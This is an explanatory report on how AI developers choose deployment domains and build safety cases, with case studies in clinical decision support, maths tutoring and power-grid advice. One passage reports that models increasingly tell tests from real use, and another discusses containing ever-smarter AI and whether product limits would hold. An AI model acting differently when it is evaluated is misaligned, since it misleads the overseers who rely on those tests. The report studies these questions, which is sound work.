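# Choosing where to deploy frontier AI, and showing that each use is safe enough

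## What a domain choice is and what assurance means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also choose which domains to deploy them in. A domain is a field of human activity, such as health, education or energy. Choosing a domain does not settle whether each use of AI there is safe enough. Assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence that it is.

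### One model, many domains

A chess program can only play chess, so its developer doesn't have to choose a domain for it. Frontier models can be used in many domains because of how developers train them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns patterns that are useful for many tasks. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Pre-training therefore gives the model some knowledge of medicine, mathematics and electrical engineering, whatever the developer later plans to sell.

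A model on its own is not something a nurse or a teacher could use. Under the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. People tie an AI to a domain mostly at this stage, by writing its instructions, connecting it to records or instruments, and deciding who sees its output. GPT-5 has answered consumers' questions in ChatGPT and analysed simulated power grids in a research laboratory. In each case, someone chose to use it there and could have chosen otherwise.

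### Three uses

A use is one specific job for the AI within a domain, with named users and a named setting. Three uses, one from each domain, show how much this definition has to cover.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses software called AI Consult to check its clinicians' decisions during visits. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, work under supervision for one more, and then treat patients of every age. AI Consult sends the patient's record to a language model whenever the clinician leaves a key field such as diagnosis or medications. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes its traffic-light display: a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician makes every final decision.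 The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special medical training but with a long prompt containing local guidelines and worked examples. In a study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

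The second use is a mathematics tutor for pupils of about 13. Hundreds of British secondary schools use the online platform Eedi in mathematics lessons. When a pupil gets the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi offers either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that put an AI model, LearnLM, into that chat with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. LearnLM drafted every message, and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced the draft before the pupil saw it. The tutors let 76.4% of drafts through with at most a character or two changed. The trial is good evidence about a supervised tutor but much weaker evidence about a chatbot alone with a 13-year-old, which is a different use.

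The third example comes from electricity, where the evidence is thinnest. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built GridMind, a prototype adviser for power grid control-room operators. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and language models pass the work to specialised software agents. One agent schedules power production. Another takes in weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail. *eGridGPT* (2024) had already proposed a language model as a virtual assistant to grid operators. *GridMind* reports consistently correct results in tests on standard grid models, with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet among the language models used. Because the tests were simulations, they don't show how operators would treat the advice during a real storm.

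Five parties have a stake in any such use. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it into use, and the user operates it or reads its output. The person affected bears the consequences, often without using the software. A regulator sets and enforces legal duties. Penda's study in Nairobi, for example, needed approval from Kenya's Ministry of Health, the country's Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County.

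| | AI Consult | LearnLM on Eedi | GridMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Google | OpenAI or Anthropic, depending on the model |
| Deployer | Penda Health | Eedi, with the schools | None yet; it would be a grid company |
| User | Clinician | Pupil, and the tutor who reviews drafts | Control-room operator |
| Person affected | Patient | Pupil | Anyone who depends on the grid |
| Who has the last word | Clinician | Tutor | Operator |

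One party can also hold more than one role. When OpenAI offers health advice to the public through its own app, it is both developer and deployer, and the user is usually the patient, with no clinician in between.

### Four ways of choosing a domain

"The company has gone into education" can describe at least four different acts.

A developer can train a model for the domain, as Google did when it fine-tuned LearnLM (trained it further on selected material) for teaching. Such training can also benefit uses outside the domain. The LearnLM Team notes that Google DeepMind has since built the same teaching abilities into Gemini, Google's general model family, so work done for schools now reaches everyone who uses Gemini.

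Building a product is a separate step that doesn't require a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. By launching a product, a company tells the public that the AI is meant for a particular purpose, so people may reasonably trust it more. The product also gives outsiders something specific to test.

Developers subsidise uses of AI through other organisations. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* describes a programme that gives partners such as nonprofits, schools and governments free or discounted access to Claude, the company's model, and help from its engineers. The developer picks the partners and pays part of the bill, while the partner usually decides what patients or pupils encounter.

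The remaining way is to restrict or refuse uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine, education and critical infrastructure. They also forbid tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* attaches conditions to particular uses. For example, a qualified person must review an AI's diagnosis before a patient relies on it, and must have the authority to change it. The policy states explicitly that the company bars no industry as such.

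A company can do several of these things in one domain, and some can encourage use while others restrict it. Anthropic, for example, subsidises education but requires human review when its model grades an exam that decides admission or graduation, unless the test is multiple-choice. A list of the domains a company favours is therefore a poor guide to what it will permit in them.

Unlike the other three, restriction matters even in domains where the developer has trained nothing, built nothing and paid for nothing, because a deployer can buy access to a general model and use it there. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap one company's model for another's. With deployers like this, a developer chooses domains mainly through its usage rules, and if it writes no rule for a domain, it has in practice allowed its model to be used there.

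### A domain is wider than a use

Health best shows how far apart the two can be. At one end, a language model might draft letters about unpaid invoices for a hospital's billing office. A bad letter causes annoyance and perhaps a wrong payment, and there is time to correct the mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but its *Digital Health Policy Navigator* directs makers of software for billing, appointments and similar office work to a provision that excludes such functions from the legal definition of a device.

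At the other end, somebody with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital tonight. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) presents the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which examined this kind of advice. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the 960 answers with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overrated 65% of the cases that were not urgent, though it did well in the middle of the range. Results with real patients may differ, because a frightened person may describe symptoms better or worse than a clinician's written case does. Even so, a chatbot's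 success at writing billing letters would not be evidence that it can recognize emergencies.

Office uses of AI in health care can also be dangerous. The FDA treats deciding whether a patient qualifies for a health benefit as office work, which falls outside device law. Anthropic counts decisions on insurance coverage and eligibility for treatment among its high-risk uses, because a wrong refusal can keep someone from care. Since the FDA's rule concerns medical devices rather than consequences for an individual, a deployer who checked only that rule would miss this risk.

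Uses in energy vary in the same way. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, reports that California's grid operator is piloting a language model to help coordinate planned maintenance. A person has time to notice a mistake in planned work, but very little time when a model is advising a control room while lines are failing, even if the same model is used for both.

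### Hazard, harm, risk and the evidence about them

Safety engineers give harm, hazard and risk precise meanings. Harm is damage such as an injury, a death or a blackout, and increasingly includes some psychological damage. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a missed emergency in a chatbot's answer. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. These definitions follow an international standard that Feakins, Habli and Morgan recommend to AI developers in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A deployer who cannot remove a hazard can still lower the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. For example, AI Consult's red pop-up makes a clinician more likely to notice a wrong prescription before the patient takes the drug, though it doesn't stop the clinician from writing one.

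Assurance usually ends in a document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", in the wording that Feakins and colleagues take from the field. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aircraft and car makers have since adopted them. AI companies find it hardest to specify the application and environment, because a general-purpose model has no given application until somebody chooses one.

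Benchmarks and randomised trials are two kinds of evidence that come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It measures what a system produces under test conditions, and it is cheap, repeatable and good for comparing models. A randomised trial measures what happens to people who have the AI, by assigning people or groups by chance to have it or go without it and then comparing how they fare. The Eedi trial randomly assigned pupils to written hints or tutoring. At the start of each tutoring session, it also randomised whether a human worked alone or reviewed LearnLM's drafts. Nobody could steer the keener pupils towards the AI, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck probably comes from the tutoring.

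### Why a general safety test says little about one use

Developers test each new model for safety before release, and a deployer can rely on some of the results. A model's reliable refusal to help build a weapon, for example, is as valuable in a clinic as anywhere else. But these tests cover particular harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that work on safety cases for frontier models concentrates on catastrophe, which one influential framework defines as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The harm from a chatbot telling one person with a heart attack to wait until morning falls far below that threshold.

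The test may also predict behaviour poorly for the harms it does cover. Bengio and colleagues write that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, which they call an "evaluation gap". They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour under test harder to interpret.

The larger difficulty is that much of what makes a use safe or unsafe lies outside the model, as Penda's experience with AI Consult shows. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers also found many cases in which clinicians ignored correct advice. While designing the second version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. That was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward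 to take back. Red warnings then appeared so often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda had to loosen the threshold. The setting also affected the choice of model. Penda valued a quick answer above the extra ability of slower "reasoning" models on hard questions, because advice has to arrive before the clinician decides. Choosing by benchmark score could therefore have led Penda to a model less suited to the job.

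In the Eedi trial, tutors edited or rewrote a quarter of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. Few of the drafts had problems with factual accuracy, which benchmarks measure well. The tutors found five factual errors, about one in 700 drafts, and nothing harmful. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of the edits, was pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions of pupils who had already understood and wanted to move on.

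Even the same error rate would have different consequences in different places. Suppose, for illustration, that AI Consult gave one piece of advice per visit and was wrong as rarely as LearnLM. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so it would still get wrong advice more than once a day, some of it about drugs. A wrong line of algebra causes a pupil some confusion, and a tutor is there to catch it. Argonne's researchers tried to prevent this kind of error in GridMind by having established engineering software, rather than the language model, produce every number. The system then verifies each number before the operator sees it. An operator would be relying on that check, which a safety test of GPT-5 alone would not cover.

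## How AI companies have chosen their domains

Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each publicly named the domains they want their AI to serve. All four include health or medicine, but they differ over education and energy, and even more in their reasons. Microsoft's AI chief writes about inspiration, Anthropic about human need, OpenAI about what its users already do, and the head of Google DeepMind about the structure of a problem. The companies wrote many of these statements to win over customers, investors or the public, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that determined their choices.

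### Microsoft AI

Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, which builds its own models. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) names three "application domains that inspire us". The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. In education, the companion would adapt lessons to each student and work alongside teachers. The second is "medical superintelligence", meaning AI that diagnoses at expert level or beyond and helps clinics plan care. The third is plentiful clean energy, which AI would help bring about by helping to design batteries and materials, run grids more efficiently and achieve fusion power. Suleyman adds that there are many more domains, which he will describe later.

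The essay's main argument is about safety. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met can say how people would keep control of a system designed to keep getting smarter. He thinks a system built for one domain, with real limits on what it may do by itself, would be easier to control. This is a reason to build AI for particular domains, but it doesn't favour these three over any others. It also applies better to a diagnostic system, which has a fairly narrow job, than to a companion, whose job of teaching, organising and comforting people is extremely broad.

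Suleyman gives further reasons for individual domains. Medicine has been his passion for as long as he has worked in AI, and Microsoft already had a promising diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a medical journal's published puzzle cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He writes that the price of energy affects the cost of everything, and cites an estimate that electricity consumption will rise 34% through 2050, partly because of data centres. Microsoft runs data centres, so it would itself gain from cheaper power, though Suleyman doesn't give that as a reason. He also doesn't explain how Microsoft AI chose its three domains or which others it considered.

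### Anthropic

Anthropic says its subsidy programme, Beneficial Deployments, chooses domains with "the greatest combination of near-term tractability and humanitarian benefit". A problem is tractable if effort is likely to bring progress. The programme covers global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. In each of these, Anthropic says, the market alone is unlikely to deliver the full benefits.

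The point about markets is convincing for rare diseases, because drug developers look for large markets. Anthropic cites estimates that the more than 7,000 rare diseases together affect at least 300 million people, and that fewer than one in twenty of these diseases has an approved therapy. An AI company that followed sales would probably neglect these patients too. The case for global health is similar, because sub-Saharan Africa has over a quarter of the world's disease burden but only 3% of its health workers. In education, Anthropic points out that most 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read a simple text.

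The same reasoning is weaker for some products that Anthropic lists under these headings. Claude for Small Business helps owners manage their operations, and Claude for Higher Education brings Claude to university campuses. Small firms and universities often lack money, but they buy software, so supporting them may do good and win future customers.

Tractability doesn't exclude much either. Anthropic distinguishes neglected diseases, many of which scientists understand well enough to develop drugs or diagnostics now, from illnesses such as Alzheimer's, which still need basic research. It supports work on both. The criterion seems to affect the kind of help Anthropic offers more than its choice of diseases.

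Energy is missing from the list, and Anthropic doesn't say why. Power companies can usually pay for their own AI, which might explain the omission. But research into cheap clean power, or help for places without reliable electricity, could plausibly have met the criterion. Anthropic's account of the programme includes no scores and no list of rejected domains, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic compared energy with other domains and ranked it low, or never compared it at all. The list covers only what Anthropic subsidises, and its models are used in energy research without that support. Argonne's researchers, for example, used a Claude model in GridMind, their prototype system for advising grid operators.

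### OpenAI

People were already asking ChatGPT, a general chatbot, about symptoms, test results and insurance before OpenAI released health products. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health care each week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Americans who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital sent over 580,000 health messages a week during four weeks in late 2025.

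OpenAI published those figures in January 2026, the same month it announced two health products. ChatGPT Health, announced on 7 January, lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI justified the product partly by demand, reporting in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That category is broader than health care because it includes diet and exercise. A small group of users had access at first, and OpenAI launched the product for adults in the US on 23 July.

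A day after the first announcement, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, with Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the early customers. The company said that clinicians are overwhelmed by paperwork, and that many use their own AI tools because their employers adopt AI too slowly. It also said that better health would serve its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. It gave a commercial reason as well, that health care is "among the fastest-growing enterprise markets adopting AI".

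Heavy use is a good reason for a company to make its answers about health safer, because people will ask health questions, some of them urgent, whether or not it launches a health product. OpenAI could do this by improving ordinary ChatGPT, without inviting people to connect their medical records. Alongside its health product, it did make such an improvement. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in June that a model available to all free users was now better at recognising when somebody may need urgent care. The usage figures support this improvement more directly than they support a new product, which may itself lead people to rely on the chatbot more.

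Demand can't be the whole explanation, because by January 2026 OpenAI had already spent two years working with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on model answers over 600,000 times. Choosing by demand also favors what people with access to ChatGPT want to ask, which may differ from what would help them most. A company that relied on message counts alone would overlook problems such as neglected tropical diseases and failing power lines.

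In education, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for universities in 2024 and, in 2025, a study mode that guides students through problems step by step. It started working with the US national laboratories, the government's large research centres, for a different kind of reason. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) presents this work as a contribution to American scientific leadership. The laboratories are taking part in the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

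OpenAI promised about 2,000 Genesis researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool. It committed another $3 million of model access to two large research campaigns, and offered participants up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million. One campaign will look for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures and practical pressures. Energy is one of several fields that could benefit, so OpenAI's commitment to energy is less direct than Suleyman's.

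The other campaign, which OpenAI calls an "Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", would map where AI can already advance science with existing knowledge, data and computing power, and where progress still requires new evidence from the physical world. Such a map could help a company compare and choose domains within science. But it would cover only how tractable problems are for AI, not how much they matter or how dangerous mistakes would be.

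### Google and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, has the most exact test of the four companies, but the test is for scientific problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, discusses it in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a friendly interview by his colleague James Manyika, a senior Google executive.

Hassabis first asks whether the problem can be described as a search through too many combinations to try one by one. He then asks whether there is enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that could generate more data. Finally, the problem must have a clear objective, meaning a quantity to maximize or minimize. If a problem meets all three conditions, the AI learns which parts of the space are promising and searches there, using the objective to compare answers.

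AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, too many to check one by one. Biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades, just enough data for AlphaFold to learn from. Hassabis suggests that the objective for a natural system like this might be the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable state. AlphaFold can predict an unfamiliar structure in seconds, whereas determining one in the laboratory often took years.

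A problem that passes the test is suitable for AI but may not be worth the effort, so DeepMind also looks for what Hassabis calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open whole branches of research. Protein folding qualified because it could help scientists understand diseases and discover drugs. Hassabis also mentions fusion, weather systems, materials design and fundamental mathematics. Fusion gives DeepMind a reason to work on energy, though fusion research is very different from advising a control room during a storm.

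The test may partly describe past successes. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gave the same three conditions after recounting DeepMind's victory in the board game Go, which meets them perfectly. DeepMind had chosen games as a training ground years before. Still, unlike inspiration or humanitarian benefit, the conditions are specific enough for an outsider to apply to a new problem and get an answer.

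In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, recommends using it "wherever you can find a good function evaluator", meaning a trustworthy way to score each proposal, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. Mathematics is ideal because the score can be indisputable. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Kohli adds that if people don't fully trust a computer model of reality, they must also check the result in the real world.

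By these standards, tutoring and health advice are poor candidates. No simulator reliably predicts what a 13-year-old will learn from a hint, and a patient may not find out for weeks whether advice was good. Yet Google trained LearnLM for teaching and put its abilities into Gemini. DeepMind's test explains a research programme built largely on specialised systems, but Google must have had other reasons for offering a general model to pupils and patients.

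DeepMind has used AI to identify eye disease from scans, and Hassabis founded a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to apply AI to drug discovery. DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins into a free public database, after consulting more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. That consultation addressed possible harm, which the three-part test leaves out. DeepMind also serves Google's own needs. Kohli's team worked on scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, where a better scheduling program makes fuller use of expensive computers.

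### Money, data, partners and regulation

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 required it to disclose much more about its business. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before such a sale, sets out its duties as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives the directors broad discretion and would permit a programme in rural clinics as well as one that sells coding tools to banks.

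Large businesses bring in much of the money. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). Before the IPO filing, the investment-research firm PitchBook had identified the coding tool Claude Code as Anthropic's main commercial advantage. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put its share of the corporate market for coding tools at 54%, and warned that relying so heavily on coding was also a risk.

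Coding also matters to Anthropic because it can help build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the AI companies closely, concludes from the filing that the core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Developers have an obvious reason to favor domains that help them improve their next model. Software is the clearest example, and literacy in low-income countries offers no comparable advantage.

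Anthropic is also under pressure to find paying uses wherever it can, because it has large bills to cover. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power by the time of its amended filing, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Fried explains that the computing contracts include minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while many customers pay by use and could leave. These figures make it unlikely that Anthropic chose its four subsidised areas for their immediate revenue, but they also show that such areas may play only a small part in deciding where Claude is used.

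The subsidies can help the business indirectly. On the day it filed to sell shares, Anthropic expanded its support for nonprofits, 25,000 of which were already using a version of Claude made for them. ABC News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Kelly, the company's head of beneficial deployments, calling the work "so core to who we are". Critics think AI companies use such gifts to win goodwill while the public worries about jobs and safety. Anthropic also has an internal motive. Nolan reports that it warned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to doubt its values, since many had joined for its safety mission. Kelly and the critics could both be right, because the same programme can help nonprofits, please the public and keep staff.

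Anthropic did not choose every use of Claude. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Some outside experts suspect that many of them were copying Claude by asking it huge numbers of questions and training other models on the answers. Usage rules can only keep a model out of a domain if the company notices who is breaking them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which take a fee. Google and Microsoft therefore earn money from Claude in domains they may never have chosen for their own models.

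DeepMind openly considers data when choosing domains, because it needs data to train scientific systems. It is harder to judge how much data matters to OpenAI's choices. OpenAI says it doesn't train its foundation models, the general models behind its products, on conversations in ChatGPT Health or on what hospitals enter into ChatGPT for Healthcare. This suggests that it didn't launch these products to collect training data. But OpenAI has asked governments to open and connect publicly funded medical data, with privacy protections, so that AI can learn from it. A company with a strong position in health would be well placed to benefit from that access.

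AI companies can enter a domain more easily when organisations there are willing to work with them. Hospitals bought OpenAI's product, the Department of Energy had already organised its laboratories into a single programme, and Anthropic reaches teachers in 63 countries through the Teach For All network. Companies have more difficulty finding people whose needs no organisation represents. Their choice of domains may therefore partly reflect which partners were ready to sign an agreement.

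Health has some of the strictest rules of any domain, so light regulation doesn't explain why companies chose it. Regulation seems to have influenced what they offer in health, and where, more than the choice of domain. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, and a product's intended purpose helps determine whether US law treats it as a medical device. It initially kept the product out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without giving a reason, though privacy and medical-device laws there are a likely one. Meanwhile, OpenAI urged the FDA to create a clearer route for consumer AI devices, arguing that data on performance across every potential disease would be neither feasible nor necessary.

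None of the four companies' statements discussed here describes a full procedure for choosing domains, including which ones the company compared, how it weighed benefit against possible harm, who decided, and what would change the decision. DeepMind's test for scientific problems comes closest. Anthropic gives a criterion but does not show how it applied it.

| Company | Domains | Stated criterion | Form of commitment |
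|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | A companion that also teaches; medicine; clean energy | Domains that "inspire us"; AI limited to a domain should be easier to control | A research team and a diagnostic system; predictions about energy |
| Anthropic | Global health, life sciences, economic mobility, education | Near-term tractability and humanitarian benefit, where markets fall short | Free or discounted access, engineers' help, shared tools and research credits |
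| OpenAI | Health, education, national science | Health: existing use, need and mission; science: American leadership | Products, better health answers for free users, and $7 million of access for Genesis research, plus discounts |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Biology and medicine, fusion, weather, materials, mathematics; teaching | Science: a huge search space, data or a simulator, a clear objective and wide impact | Research systems, a free protein database, a drug-discovery company, and teaching abilities in Gemini |

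## Testing whether a choice serves the company's wider goals

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they want advanced AI to be safe and to benefit people widely. Working in a useful domain doesn't automatically advance that aim. Five arguments connect a company's choice of domain to the aim: domain-specific systems are easier to control, gradual release teaches developers and society how to handle AI, protective uses should come first, visible benefits fulfil a company's mission, and revenue pays for safety research. Outsiders can at least partly check the premises of all five.

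### Are domain-specific systems easier to control?

Suleyman distinguishes containing an AI (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He thinks both are easier when a system serves one domain and has little autonomy, and that such systems can deliver almost all the benefits of AI. If he is right on both points, companies should build them instead of a single system that beats people at everything. His example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

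MAI-DxO is software that guides a general-purpose language model through a diagnosis, not a medical model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "orchestrator". The software has one model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diseases, Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would tell them apart, Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship objects to wasteful spending, and Dr. Checklist looks for mistakes. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

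The MAI-DxO orchestrator works with many models. Microsoft's researchers tried it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and it raised the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Other researchers ran the same design on three general models of their own choosing (*GraphDx*, 2026). Most of the diagnostic skill seems to come from the underlying model. With only brief instructions, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the test cases. One version of MAI-DxO raised this only to 79.9%, though it cut the estimated cost of care by more than two-thirds. o3 can also write software and draft contracts, and MAI-DxO doesn't remove those abilities. The product built around the model is what limits the system to medicine.

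Suleyman could reply that limits built into a product still constrain the AI. A hospital can give the software access only to records and test orders, and require a doctor to approve each order, which would make accidents there less likely. But this wouldn't limit the same model in other products, and limits that contain a weak model may not contain a much stronger one. The strength of those limits matters a great deal to Suleyman's argument because his main worry is AI that keeps getting smarter.

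His argument is more convincing for models that are themselves narrow. Nobody could turn AlphaFold, for example, into an office assistant by changing the software around it. Such a model is very unlikely to escape human control, although people could still misuse what it produces.

Since Suleyman published the argument, Microsoft has built both general and specialised models. In June 2026, Suleyman announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch, in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026). In a speech that day, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he cited a mathematics test as a measure of the model's "general-purpose reasoning abilities". Microsoft also lets developers tune the weights of its new models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and this tuning might weaken a limit that Microsoft had trained in. In eWeek's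 *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman calls the new models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence".

On the same day, Microsoft announced that it was developing a separate health model with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals, and other organisations will get access after it has been validated. This is closer to what Suleyman proposed in 2025, because one expert institution will observe the model in use before anyone else uses it. In the announcement, Microsoft promises the broadest possible clinical ability but describes no limits on what else the model could do.

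A developer can find out whether the limits are in the model or the product by taking the model out of the product and giving it an unrelated task, such as finding a flaw in a computer program. If the model does well, the product is what restricts it to one domain, so the safety case has to show that users, employees and attackers can't easily get around the product.

### Learning from gradual release

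OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it worried about malicious uses. At the time, it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach iterative deployment.

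The argument needs three premises: real use reveals problems that tests miss, the lessons still apply to the next model, and the company acts on them before it releases that model. If all three hold, then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", as OpenAI puts it. OpenAI had also said earlier that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. Health and education seem well suited to this approach, because doctors and teachers can recognise many of an AI's mistakes.

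Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objects that this reasoning shifts the burden of proof. In his view, it subtly pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A safety case instead requires the developer or deployer to show that a use is safe enough before it begins.

The history of technology partly supports both OpenAI and Brundage. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, by a group of computer scientists and policymakers, observes that people often can't predict a technology's harmful side effects until it is in wide use, and gives social networking as the main example. OpenAI is therefore right that tests miss things. But by the time a company has learned from a wide release, millions of people may have been harmed. For high-stakes domains, the group recommends rigorous trials before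 wide deployment and monitoring afterwards.

Whether OpenAI's argument holds in practice depends on what the company learned and which later decisions those lessons changed. Two years after first giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI wrote that real-world deployment had taught it things about misuse that it couldn't have learned otherwise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more specific case. During limited internal use of a new model, the company found problems that its tests had missed, paused access, wrote new tests and later restored limited access. This lesson clearly changed a decision, but it came from closely watched use inside the company, so it is better evidence for starting small than for launching a product to the public.

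OpenAI's health products could provide a better test. In June 2026, OpenAI announced an improvement in recognising urgent cases. This would be evidence for iterative deployment if the company could trace the improvement to something it learned from ChatGPT Health's first users. If the improvement came from the physicians who had been advising OpenAI for years, the company could have made it without launching the product.

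Some lessons also last longer than others. Penda Health learned that AI Consult's advice was no use once the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, and this will probably be true of any future model. But a lesson about how a particular model behaves may be out of date within a year. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The claim that society gets time to adapt is less certain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and a hospital needs a year to evaluate one. The releases may seem gradual to the developer, but the hospital will always be several models behind.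 To give institutions such as hospitals and schools time to adapt, a developer would have to keep old versions available for longer or help them evaluate new ones faster.

### Putting protective uses first

In the early 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce large dangers and slowing down those that create them. The idea is now called differential technology development. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors later argued that governments and research funders can lower risk by getting protective technologies ready before dangerous ones spread. Their approach also includes safer substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a related program called defensive acceleration, which favors defensive technologies that don't require anyone to gain central control.

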